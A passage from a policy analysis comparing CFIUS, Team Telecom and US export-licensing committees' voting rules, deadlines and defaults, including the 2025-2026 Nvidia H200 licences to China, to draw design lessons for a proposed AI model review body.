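Investigations went from rare to routine, but the share of notices that reached the President hardly changed. The rule that lets one member force an investigation may have contributed to the rise in investigations. The wider powers that Congress gave the committee in 2018 also contributed, and greater suspicion of Chinese buyers probably did too. Presidents allowed both purchases they ruled on in the earlier period and prohibited all nine in the later one.

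In 2025 the committee reviewed 207 notices and investigated 114 of them. Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51. They usually withdrew after the committee told them that the deal posed a risk, because they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. Companies abandoned ten deals, three of them for commercial reasons. In the other seven, the committee could find no adequate conditions or the companies refused the ones it proposed. Presidents prohibited two more of the deals notified that year.

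The committee adopted conditions for 25 notices, or 12%. For 15 of these, it cleared the deal under a mitigation agreement. Most of the others involved temporary protections or terms for the buyer's exit. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) noted that the share with conditions was the same as in the previous year, while withdrawals and abandonments had increased. At the end of 2025, the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions from all years.

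### Real bargaining or pressure to withdraw

Consensus gives members a reason to bargain. An agency that fears a deal needs the others' approval to impose conditions, and they need its consent to clear the deal, so a set of conditions is often the only result both sides can accept. Homeland Security obtained its assurances from Dubai Ports World through this kind of negotiation. Under majority vote, the economic departments could have cleared the purchase without asking the company for anything.

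The conditions have also broadened since GAO's review. In 2005 Treasury considered Defense's supply of integrated circuits a matter of industrial policy. The committee's report for 2025 lists guarantees of continued supply to the government among its ordinary conditions, along with limits on sharing technology and a requirement to keep certain facilities in the United States. Defense lost the argument over one agreement, but the committee later adopted much of Defense's view. If the committee had instead outvoted Defense in 2005, it might have had less reason to reconsider.

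Critics of consensus can point to the same 2005 agreement as a compromise that satisfied everyone but did little to protect security. The statute now requires conditions to resolve the security concern, which should prevent such a compromise. But the committee itself decides whether they do, and by then its members may be tired of arguing. Nobody outside the government can check that decision because, as the legal scholar Zaring observed, the committee doesn't disclose its deliberations or explain its decisions. The seven abandonments of 2025 are equally hard to judge. All seven buyers may have been dangerous, or one agency may have held out until a harmless company gave up because its financing was about to expire.

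The rules do limit one abuse of the veto. An agency may not use its CFIUS powers to extract concessions from a company under another law it enforces. Defense cannot, for example, threaten to hold up a purchase until the buyer settles an unrelated contract dispute. The order has no similar rule against agencies trading favours.

The committee could make its record easier to judge without revealing any company's secrets. Its annual report breaks notices down by country and industry but has no section on disagreements among members. Each year, it could report how many cases drew an objection from a member and the rank of the officials who settled each one, which would help Congress tell whether members bargain or merely defer. An AI body could publish the same figures from its first year.

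An AI review body should be more careful about withdrawals than CFIUS once was. A purchase that has not closed does no harm while the buyer reconsiders, and neither does an unreleased model. But if the public already uses the model, letting the developer withdraw from review leaves the risk in place, as it did with the internet backbone company. The body should then set temporary limits on the model before agreeing to a withdrawal.

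### Team Telecom's written tie-breaker

Team Telecom, another American committee, reviews security risks much like those CFIUS handles but decides by a different rule. It advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on the security risks of foreign involvement in communications licences and undersea cables. Executive Order 13913, which President Trump signed in April 2020, gave it a formal structure. The Attorney General chairs it, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are the other members. They must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they decide by majority vote, and the Attorney General breaks a tie.

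Treasury, State, Commerce and the Trade Representative have a full say on CFIUS but only advise Team Telecom. If they oppose a plan to refuse a licence or impose unusual conditions, the chair must tell the President before the recommendation goes to the FCC, but they cannot block the recommendation by withholding consent. Defense also has less power on Team Telecom. It can force a CFIUS investigation alone, but it needs the support of Justice or Homeland Security to win a vote on Team Telecom.

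The older, informal version of Team Telecom had neither a voting rule nor a deadline. China Mobile, a state-owned operator, applied for an American licence in 2011, and the agencies did not recommend refusal until 2018. In June 2020, two months after the new order, the committee recommended that the FCC refuse a direct cable link between the United States and Hong Kong. The improvement may be due more to deadlines and worsening relations with China than to the voting rule. The three members all have security missions and had little to disagree about in the best-known cases, which involved Chinese companies or territory. No public case has yet tested the tie-breaker.

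Team Telecom also has to persuade an independent regulator. Its recommendations to the FCC are often public and give reasons, and a company can answer them before the FCC decides. China Telecom did so after Team Telecom recommended revoking its licence in 2020. The FCC revoked the licence in 2021, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022. A company that abandons a purchase under pressure from CFIUS gets no public explanation or ruling.

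Like Team Telecom, an AI body could seek consensus first and vote if that fails. Members would still have a reason to bargain, since each would prefer a settlement to losing a vote. A holdout could no longer send a case to a President whose answer everyone knew. But if Commerce and State had votes alongside the security departments, unlike on Team Telecom, even splits would be common, and the chair's department would decide many of the most contested cases.

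## Export licensing: what a deciding chair and majority votes have produced

An agency that opposes an export licence has to convince the chair of the Operating Committee or win a vote higher up, whereas a single CFIUS member can keep a deal from clearing. Even when three of the four voting agencies agree, the chair can decide against them. That happened about 20 times a year from fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2019, according to figures BIS gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

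### Who decides at each level

Under *Executive Order 12981, Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995), the Commerce Secretary appoints the Operating Committee's chair, who usually decides alone. Commerce also has a separate representative on the committee, so the department is a party to disputes that its own appointee decides. A losing agency can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP), then to the Export Administration Review Board (EARB), where department heads or their deputies vote, and finally to the President.

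The order requires an agency that recommends denying a licence to give reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support the denial, but an agency that recommends approval does not have to do either. A Defense official who distrusts a buyer must therefore tie that concern to a specific rule.

| Level | Who decides on a licence | If the vote splits evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee, most cases | The chair alone | No vote takes place |
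| Operating Committee, satellites and some jet-engine technology | A majority of the agencies | The orders set no rule |
| ACEP | A majority of the agencies, at assistant-secretary level | The Operating Committee chair's decision stands |
| EARB | A majority of department heads | The order sets no rule |
| President | The President alone | Not applicable |

Even splits became more likely in 1999, when the number of voting agencies fell from five to four.

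President Clinton added the exception ten months after the original order, in *Executive Order 13020, Amendment to Executive Order 12981* (Federal Register, 1996). It covers commercial communications satellites and "hot-section" technology for the hottest parts of aircraft engines. The government was moving these items from the munitions list, which State oversees, to Commerce's list. Commerce gained control of the licences, but the other departments gained a vote on them at the first level.

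In 2018 Congress extended the majority-vote exception to emerging and foundational technology, a category for new or basic technologies that matter to national security. But the U.S. Code, under *War and National Defense*, provides that such matters "may be decided by majority vote", which permits a vote without requiring one.

### How a majority can take a company off the Entity List

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, the End-User Review Committee must vote unanimously to take a company off the Entity List. If the vote is not unanimous, a member that wanted the company removed can appeal to the ACEP, where a majority is enough.

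Appeals could greatly improve a harmless company's chance of removal from the list. In the earlier four-agency example, that chance is 41.0% at the first vote. If a member appealed every failed attempt and the assistant secretaries voted as their staff had, it would double to 81.9%. The chance of removing a dangerous company would also rise, from 0.8% to 8.4%. However, only a member agency can appeal, so a company that no agency chooses to help stays on the list.

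The chair also has some control over what comes to a vote. Any member can propose a change to the list, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. But the 30 days begin only when the chair, who comes from Commerce, circulates the proposal, and the rules set no deadline for circulating it.

A review of BIS by the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that only the chair could bring a listing to a vote. It also cited Yangtze Memory Technologies, a state-owned Chinese chip maker. The committee's chairman at the time, Michael McCaul, had urged Commerce in 2021 to list the company, and the review put the total delay at nearly two years, but it did not establish that the chair had held the proposal back. A charter could remove suspicion that the chair is delaying a proposal by setting a time limit for the decision that runs from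 the day a member files it. In April 2026 the committee voted 44 to 0 for H.R. 8169, a bill to speed up these decisions, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

### The veto that Commerce resisted in 1999

The licensing committees might have had a rule more like CFIUS's. In 1999 a House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, which had investigated China's acquisition of American technology, recommended that licences require the agencies' unanimous approval. A draft Senate bill proposed the same requirement. Roger Majak, the Commerce official who chaired the ACEP, argued against unanimity in a speech published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (1999).

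Majak objected that a veto lets an agency block a licence by "just saying 'no'", whether or not it has any facts, whereas an agency that needs votes has to persuade the others with facts. Majak said that the existing process reached consensus in more than 90% of cases, and that the agencies agreed when the facts were compelling, whether those facts pointed to approval or denial.

Both CFIUS and the licensing committees require objectors to give reasons, which could reduce this problem. But a weak reason is enough for a determined agency if nobody else can reject it. Under majority vote, the other members can outvote an objector whose reason they find weak.

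Majak also denied that Commerce dominated licensing, since it had "one vote out of four" and any department could take a case to the President. That was true at the appeal levels, but at the Operating Committee, where most disputes end, Commerce's appointee usually decided without a vote. If having to persuade colleagues improves the evidence, as Majak argued, that is a reason for the Operating Committee to vote too.

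### Sixty decisions against the majority

The figures that BIS gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee cover three fiscal years, all of them during Mi-Yong Kim's time as chair.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications escalated to the Operating Committee | 336 | 326 | 380 | 1,042 |
| Decided without consensus | 112 | 121 | 179 | 412 |
| Approved without consensus | 66 | 66 | 123 | 255 |
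| Denied without consensus | 46 | 48 | 47 | 141 |
| Returned without action, no consensus | 0 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Decided against the agency majority | 18 | 19 | 23 | 60 |
| Appealed to the ACEP | 17 | 26 | 18 | 61 |

The outcomes listed for 2018 add up to 120 rather than 121, a discrepancy too small to affect the argument.

The 60 decisions against the majority are 14.6% of the cases decided without consensus but only 5.8% of all cases escalated. Each side uses the denominator that helps it: the House committee counted only cases without consensus when it wrote that the chair sided with a lone member more than 10% of the time, while Kim's defence, published by Bass, Berry & Sims, starts from the whole caseload, of which only about 1% is escalated. On that basis, the chair overrode a majority in fewer than one in 1,000 applications.

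Whether decisions against the majority became more or less common between 2017 and 2019 depends on the denominator. They fell from 16.1% to 12.8% of cases without consensus, but rose from 5.4% to 6.1% of all escalated cases.

The 14.6% figure better measures how independently the chair acts, because the chair's power matters only when the agencies still disagree. The 5.8% figure better shows how much of the committee's work a majority rule would have changed. Neither figure supports Representative Rich McCormick's claim to the House in March 2024 that the chair had ignored everybody else's objections 60% of the time (Congressional Record, *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process*, 2024). McCormick had first correctly cited a 60% increase in decisions without consensus, from 112 to 179.

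In the three years with published figures, the agencies agreed in 60% of the escalated cases, and by 2019 the share was down to 53%. Kim's own summary was therefore also generous in saying that the "vast majority" of the chair's decisions in recent years had reflected unanimous recommendations. Kim remained in the post until June 2021, though, so the summary may also cover later years in which the agencies agreed more often.

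The table's split between approvals and denials supports the critics better than the figures they emphasised. Denials without consensus hardly changed over the three years, while approvals without consensus rose from 66 to 123. Almost all the growth in contested decisions therefore came from approvals that at least one agency had opposed. Still, in at least 100 of the 123 approvals in 2019, either most agencies favoured the sale or they split evenly.

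The published figures do not break down the 60 decisions by outcome, which would help test the House committee's suspicion that the chair was siding with Commerce. A decision to refuse a sale that only Defense opposed would also count as one of the 60. The figures also omit the number of two-to-two splits, so nobody outside government can calculate what a different tie rule would have done. An AI body could publish its chair's decisions by outcome and its number of ties each year without naming a company or describing a model.

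In 2019 the chair decided 23 cases against the majority, but agencies appealed only 18 cases in total. In at least five cases, then, the agencies in the majority did not appeal, although their superiors had enough votes on the ACEP to reverse the decision. The House committee blamed the short time for appeals and the paperwork they require. Some agencies may also have found the chair's reasoning sound or thought the sale too minor to take to an assistant secretary.

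Later figures are less detailed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* counts 614 cases before the Operating Committee, 62% more than in 2019. Forty-five of the 614 were appealed to the ACEP, a rate of 7.3%, which is within the 5% to 10% that Kim gave as normal. The report does not separate unanimous decisions from contested ones, so it cannot show whether the chair overrode majorities more or less often as the caseload grew.

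### A neutral judge or a biased one

Kim compared the chair to a neutral judge who applies the regulations and written policy to the facts instead of following personal views. The officials on the Operating Committee are civil servants, and Kim thought this was apparently meant to keep their decisions out of politics. An agency that disliked a rule's result was supposed to seek a change to the rule, not an exception in one case. Kim wrote that when the chair rejected Defense's advice, either the facts did not support it or it did not meet the regulatory requirements for a denial. Outsiders can't check this claim because the committee's discussions are confidential.

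Stephen Coonen saw the same process from the Defense Department, reviewing technology exports there for nearly 14 years before resigning in protest at policy towards China. In *Emerging Technology and the Failure of US Export Control Policies*, testimony to Congress, Coonen (2023) called the licence review biased and controlled by BIS. Coonen's main complaint was that once officials approve one sale of a technology to China, exporters and agencies cite it as precedent for the next, which makes a single bad decision very hard to reverse.

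Kim and Coonen were both describing the habit of deciding like cases alike, which Kim saw as protecting exporters from arbitrary treatment and Coonen saw as turning an early mistake into policy. Consistency is more valuable when the original decision was sound and circumstances have changed little, which may be true of machine tools for a familiar civilian factory. It is less valuable for AI, because a judgement that a certain chip was too weak to matter could be out of date within a year. An AI body's precedents should therefore expire unless the members renew them.

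Kim's advice to change the rule also assumes that the other departments can do so. According to Coonen, they can propose new controls, but Commerce must agree to any control that the United States imposes alone, and it rarely does. They also cannot appeal if BIS decides that a product needs no licence. The Operating Committee votes only on licence applications, and the House committee found that nearly 98% of exports to China of items on Commerce's control list went without a licence in 2020.

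In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8036 by only 25 votes to 19. The bill would address part of this problem by letting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy submit proposed rules to the EARB. Members were much more willing to change how agencies vote on individual licences than to let other departments bypass Commerce when proposing rules.

The House committee's review recommended majority votes for every licence before the Operating Committee. It reported that Coonen wanted to go further, with a two-two split defeating the licence and a majority vote to deny being final, with no appeal to the ACEP. Three civil servants could then refuse a sale without the dissenting department's leaders being able to appeal, while approvals would remain open to challenge.

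Majority votes would not have given the critics everything they wanted. The review described an application to export controlled technology to a company on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense argued for approval because the export had no link to the reason for the listing. State was concerned, but the sale went ahead. Even if Energy had sided with State, the vote would have been tied two to two. Coonen also complained that Defense's own leaders cited precedent to approve sales and did not resist when BIS removed conditions Defense had asked for. Giving Defense a stronger vote would not help much if those leaders used it the same way.

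The comparison with a judge has a more basic limit. A chair without a clear policy to apply has to make one, and a civil servant working alone is badly placed to do that. Kim's account of cases involving Chinese technology companies illustrates the problem. BIS began requiring licences for even lower-level technology bound for Huawei in 2019 and for the chip maker SMIC in 2020. The rules did not make clear which sales to approve, and the Operating Committee received a massive number of disputes. By October 2021 Kim, who had just left the post, found the outcome of many such cases very difficult to guess.

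An AI body would begin in much the same position, because it would have few past rulings on how capable a model must be before its release is too dangerous. In Kim's description of the ACEP, political officials resolve cases in which the policy is unclear, and their decisions guide the Operating Committee in later ones. An AI charter could similarly send the first case of each kind straight to senior officials. If a developer wanted to release the first model that could guide a novice through a particular step in making a pathogen, the officials would vote and write down the standard they applied. A chair could then apply that standard to later models.

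### What H.R. 7962 would change

McCormick's bill, the *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require majority votes in more of the Operating Committee's cases. It would change "may be decided" to "shall be decided" in the 2018 statute, making votes mandatory for satellites, hot-section technology, and emerging or foundational technology. It would also require votes on all matters relating to Russia and to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, including China. Any disputed application to sell H200 chips to a Chinese company would therefore go to a vote.

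The bill fixes the list of embargoed countries as it stood the day before enactment, so State could not later add countries to the voting rule or remove them from it by amending its own regulations.

If the committee could not reach a majority, its chair would decide. Under Coonen's proposal, by contrast, a tie would deny the licence.

| How the four agencies split | Most cases now | H.R. 7962, for the cases it covers | Coonen's proposal |
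|---|---|---|---|
| Three for approval, one against | The chair decides | Approved, subject to appeal | Approved, subject to appeal |
| Two against two | The chair decides | The chair decides, subject to appeal | Denied |
| One for approval, three against | The chair decides | Denied, subject to appeal | Denied, with no appeal |

Under H.R. 7962, Commerce would need one ally to approve a sale if the chair agreed with it, while Defense would need two allies to guarantee a denial at the first level. Under Coonen's rule, Defense would need one ally and Commerce two.

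In the four-agency example, about 159 of the 1,000 cases end in a tie, and 13 of those are dangerous. If the chair approved every tie, it would in effect take three objections to block a case, or two if every tie were denied, as under Coonen's rule. H.R. 7962 allows either result, or anything between them, depending on who holds the chair.

As before, the stricter rule is worthwhile only if a mistaken approval does more than about 11 times as much harm as a mistaken denial. If half the cases were dangerous, that threshold would fall to about 0.6 times. This gives some support to Coonen's rule for sales to buyers with known military links, but much less for ordinary commercial sales. A charter could use a different tie rule for each kind of sale.

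H.R. 7962 would probably have a modest effect on outcomes. Ties would still go to the chair, and a majority for approval would usually prevail under either system. The bill would mainly affect decisions like the 60 that went against a majority, and only those involving the listed countries and technologies. The burden of appealing to the ACEP, which now falls on three overruled agencies, would fall on a lone dissenter. The bill also adds no rule for an even split on the ACEP. At present such a split leaves the chair's decision in force, but the chair would have made no decision in a case decided by vote. A charter could avoid this gap by providing that a tie on appeal leaves the lower body's decision in force, however that body reached it.

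The House passed the same text as H.R. 6602 in March 2024. In the Congressional Record of that debate, the Democrat Susan Wild supported letting the chair decide tie votes because it should reduce appeals and speed up the process. The Lobby News' *H.R. 6602* shows that the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, but shows no Senate vote. The bill expired with that Congress.

McCormick introduced H.R. 7962 in March 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April. No further action had followed by late May, according to wtfvote.us' *Export Dispute Resolution Act*. In June McCormick submitted the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), but submission does not guarantee a vote.

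The House passed its defence bill in July, mostly along party lines (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' versions in mid-October, when the Senate's was still the one its Armed Services Committee had written. McCormick will have to introduce the voting rule a third time unless it becomes law, in the defence bill or on its own, before the new Congress meets in January.

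## Setting the escalation path, the deadlines and the default

A majority on the ACEP can reverse a decision by the Operating Committee's chair only if an overruled agency appeals within five days. A charter therefore has to settle three things together, because each affects the others: who may appeal and what an appeal requires, how long each level has, and what happens if time runs out. Doubling the time for appeals without extending the overall deadline leaves senior officials less time to decide. If a case counts as approved once the deadline passes, a member that favours approval can get it by doing nothing.

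### The CFIUS clock and the export clock

CFIUS has 45 days to review a notice after Treasury accepts it. If a concern remains, the committee has 45 more days to investigate. In extraordinary circumstances Treasury can add 15 days at the written request of the lead agency's head. The President then has 15 days to announce a decision.

Export licensing has more stages than CFIUS review, and they are shorter. Under the 1995 order, Commerce has nine days to refer an application to the other departments, which have 30 days to make recommendations. If they disagree, the Operating Committee's chair has 14 days to decide. The dispute can then go to two higher levels and finally to the President.

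| Stage | CFIUS | Export licences |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 45 days | 9 days to refer the application, 30 for recommendations |
| Dispute among members | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | 14 days for the chair's decision |
| Appeals to higher committees | None | 5 days to appeal and 11 to decide at the ACEP, then the same at the EARB |
| President | 15 days | 5 days to appeal, then no limit |
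| Longest case | 120 days | 90 days, plus the President's time |
| If time runs out | No automatic clearance | No automatic licence, but a silent agency counts as not objecting |

Real cases can take longer than the table suggests. The export clock stops while an applicant answers an agency's questions, while officials check a buyer abroad, and during any delay the applicant agrees to. Applicants who still hope for a licence will rarely refuse a delay. The chair's 14-day limit is also less strict in practice than in the order, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* gives 14 days as an average.

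### How a short appeal window favours the first decision

If the chair approves a sale on a Thursday, an agency that opposed it has until Tuesday to appeal, because the export rules count calendar days. Its staff have three working days to write up the case, explain it to a senior official who may never have heard of it, and get a signature. The chair has had the file for about two weeks and doesn't have to do anything more. If the signature comes on Wednesday, the approval stands, however strong the objection.

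The exporter may also have influenced the chair directly. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, applicants can present information in person at an open session of the committee. The assistant secretary who decides whether to appeal will usually know about that session only from staff notes.

The same five-day limit applies to an agency that supports a sale the chair has refused. The short window makes the chair's decision harder to overturn whether it is an approval or a refusal, which makes Commerce's power to appoint the chair important.

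Lengthening the appeal window would help, but it would delay cases that nobody wants to appeal. In fiscal 2023, agencies appealed 45 of the Operating Committee's 614 cases, so five extra days could have delayed as many as 569 others. A charter could instead require that a case move up automatically whenever the chair decides against a majority, unless the agencies in that majority waive the appeal. Between fiscal 2017 and 2019, this rule would have added at most 60 cases to the 61 that agencies appealed. The charter could still require a senior signature for appeals by lone dissenters, because that requirement discourages appeals over trivial points.

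### How refiling restarts the clock

Companies can restart the CFIUS clock by withdrawing and refiling a notice, as they did with most of the notices they withdrew in 2025. A company that withdraws on the 89th day and refiles gets up to 90 more days of review and investigation.

The reset often suits everyone involved, because agencies get time to negotiate conditions and the company avoids a recommendation to block its deal. But it lets the committee meet every statutory deadline in a case that lasts most of a year. Refiling can also change who makes the final decision, as Nippon Steel's refiling nearly did by moving its case past an election. An AI body could allow one reset per case and record who asked for it. Otherwise it would count each of the longest cases as two shorter ones in its published average.

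### The H200 licences from December 2025 to December 2026

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. Commerce then referred the licence applications to State, Energy and Defense. At that point, such applications still faced a presumption of denial under BIS's rules.

BIS announced a new rule on 13 January 2026 that took effect two days later, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Officials would now consider each application on its merits if the exporter showed that the sale would not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. The Chinese buyer also needed compliance procedures that included screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. This reversed the usual order, because the President had announced the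 result and the departments had then begun their review before BIS issued the rule they were supposed to apply.

Commerce had finished its analysis by early February, but State was pressing for tougher restrictions on how China could use the chips, according to a Financial Times account relayed by Tanna and Mishra (2026) in *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*. They added that Chinese customers were not ordering until they knew whether licences would come and on what conditions. On 24 February, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026).

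Large approvals followed in the spring. In November Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records, which the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the most detailed disclosure ever made under the export-control statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million the two companies had requested. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Defense Department had identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

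Few of these chips reached China in the first half of the year. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Mast's committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes a fuller answer, which included the phrase "very few shipments against licenses".

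By then Beijing was issuing its own import licences case by case, so the American review was no longer the only obstacle. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries, but that most of the chips they were licensed to buy had to stay outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026).

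Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped selling the licensed chips to China. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on them were needed. Nvidia, defending its limited shipments as legal and authorized, said the review and licensing had taken more than half a year, at least twice the 90-day benchmark. The benchmark was therefore a poor guide to when the company could expect an answer, though the delay alone doesn't prove that any department missed a deadline, because the clock can stop.

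### What the agencies could still decide

The President decided that China could have some H200s, but his announcement left open which companies would get them, how many, and on what conditions. The quantities suggest that the licensing process made a difference, although Commerce may have cut them on its own.

An outright objection had little chance because, as in the Nippon Steel case, the final decision lay with a President who had already announced a preference. Asking for tighter conditions was a better tactic because the President had promised sales to "approved customers" without setting out the terms. This may explain why State reportedly sought conditions instead of a refusal.

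Choosing the buyers was the task most clearly left to the agencies, and there are signs that they did it badly. New York Times reporters visited the Beijing address of New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that Commerce had cleared to assemble H200 servers, and found an empty space with wires hanging from the ceiling. According to Times of AI, it was the second approved company that the New York Times had found with no visible presence at its listed address. BIS responded that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks.

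Pressure for speed may have contributed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, two of them said that he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections. The Operating Committee's chair may overrule the agencies, so approving a sale over objections is not improper in itself. It would be improper if Kessler's instruction replaced the chair's judgement, or if the objecting departments never got their five days to appeal. Stanciuc's account does not establish whether either happened.

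A charter cannot stop a President from announcing a result, but it can require the body to write down which questions the announcement left open and decide them under its normal rules. Under such a rule, the members would have had to approve each H200 buyer separately, and Defense could have objected to New Matrix without opposing the President's policy.

### Delay as a hidden veto

A department that controls the timing of a decision can cut off a foreign buyer or protect one without winning a vote. An exporter cannot ship without a licence, so a department that keeps asking questions can block a sale without giving the reasons that a formal denial requires. Delay has the opposite effect with the Entity List, because a foreign company can keep buying until the government lists it. In July Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that Commerce had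 not added a Chinese company since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. The department had reportedly held off listing the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing (AsiaOne reported both points).

Delays have affected ordinary exporters too. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were stalled, and quoted an official who called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. BIS's own average for 2025 was 62 days, up from 38 in fiscal 2023. That is well inside the 90-day benchmark, but the hardest cases could still take much longer. If nine applications in ten took 40 days, the tenth could take 260 days and the average would still be 62. It would be more useful to know what share of cases pass 90 days and which department held each of them longest.

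Meeks and Darrell Issa, a Republican, have sponsored a bill to limit licensing to 90 days. The 1995 order has set the same limit for three decades, so the bill's value depends on what happens when officials miss the deadline. If nothing happens, they can treat a statutory limit much as they have treated the order's.

A department can also delay a decision after losing the argument over it. Six unnamed sources told Axios that Trump approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips in May, in August and again on 5 November, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler resisted. After the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly offered to "develop some options and come back". Commerce disputed part of this account. If it is broadly right, the other departments took the dispute to the president three times and won, but Commerce still had to draft the measure it opposed. A charter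 can reduce this risk by giving every decision an effective date and naming a second official who may sign the order if the first has not done so by then.

Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026) describes a reported internal "shot clock" that CFIUS uses to escalate cases so that officials decide them sooner. The committee has not published it as a rule, and companies cannot enforce it. It could still speed up decisions, because a deputy secretary who receives a stalled case has to either settle it or take responsibility for the delay. But without published figures, Congress cannot tell whether it has shortened reviews or merely hurried officials into clearing deals.

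Treasury has also been testing a less risky way to save time. Since mid-2025, its Known Investor Program has collected routine information from repeat foreign investors before they file. An AI body could keep a current file on each frontier developer's ownership and security practices, so it could spend the days after a submission testing the new model.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and a waiting period in Congress

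Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act 11 days after Trump's H200 announcement. The act would give Congress a role in licensing advanced chips, much as it oversees arms sales, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *chip export bill advances in house foreign affairs* (2026).

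In June Mast submitted a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the House Rules Committee published the amendment. Before approving a covered chip sale to China, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the proposed licence, the buyer's name, the quantity and the analysis behind the decision. It would also have to certify that the buyer would not support the Chinese military. BIS could issue the licence after 30 days unless Congress enacted a joint resolution against it. The period would be 60 days for licences submitted between 10 July and 7 September.

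Congress would find that power hard to use. The President can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution. A President who had personally announced a chip sale would probably veto any resolution against it. In practice, the Act would give Congress advance notice and a month to embarrass the administration. That might still have helped with the H200. Commerce gave Congress a confidential list of the applications, but the public saw the details only in November, six months after BIS approved most of a million chips.

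The June amendment also contained a strict default. It would have cancelled existing licences and required BIS to deny new applications within one business day. This ban would have lasted until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, which had no due date. Commerce would have had to write the strategy with Defense, Energy, State and the White House science office, so any of them that favoured the ban could have prolonged it by delaying agreement on a draft.

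The Senate's defence bill gained its own version of the Act in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the measures and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. The Act would now bar, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is a generation ahead of the H200. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Leaders expected to release the full defence bill within days.

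If the Act passes in that form and the 30 days follow the existing process, a fully contested H200 licence could take 120 days, plus any time the President takes to decide. The extra 30 days would also apply to licences on which every department agreed.

### Choosing a default for AI cases

The voluntary review of frontier models allows up to 30 days and has no stated default. The full export process would take three times as long, so a body working within that limit needs shorter stages. Agencies could have 14 days to file findings, the chair three days to decide, and a losing member two days to give notice of appeal. Senior officials could then have five days, leaving six for the cabinet or the President. Each stage would be tight, and the schedule would work only if agencies had their testers ready before a model arrived.

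The charter can make approval the default if the body hasn't decided by the 30th day. Officials then can't block a harmless release by neglecting it, and most releases probably are harmless. But a member that favours release can get a model approved by stalling, and so can a developer that answers questions slowly. Pausing the deadline while the developer owes answers would stop the developer from gaining by delay, but a member could still stall.

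Denial by default gives the same advantage to opponents of a release. A department could hold up a model indefinitely by asking for more tests. Denial would also need a new statute, because the June order cannot create a licensing requirement.

The default should depend on why the body missed the deadline, so that developers are not penalized for the government's staff shortages. In the four-agency example, 50 of 1,000 cases are dangerous. If a backlog caused the delay, the body has learned nothing about the case, and denial is the better default only if a mistaken approval does more than 19 times as much harm as a mistaken denial. If the agencies examined the case and split two against two, the threshold falls to about 11 times, because dangerous cases are more common among ties.

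A restriction that expires avoids some of these problems. It limits the model for a fixed period while the agencies finish their work, then lapses unless they vote to extend it. If Lutnick's June restrictions on Anthropic's models had worked this way, Commerce would have had to persuade other departments to extend them, instead of Anthropic having to persuade Commerce to lift them.

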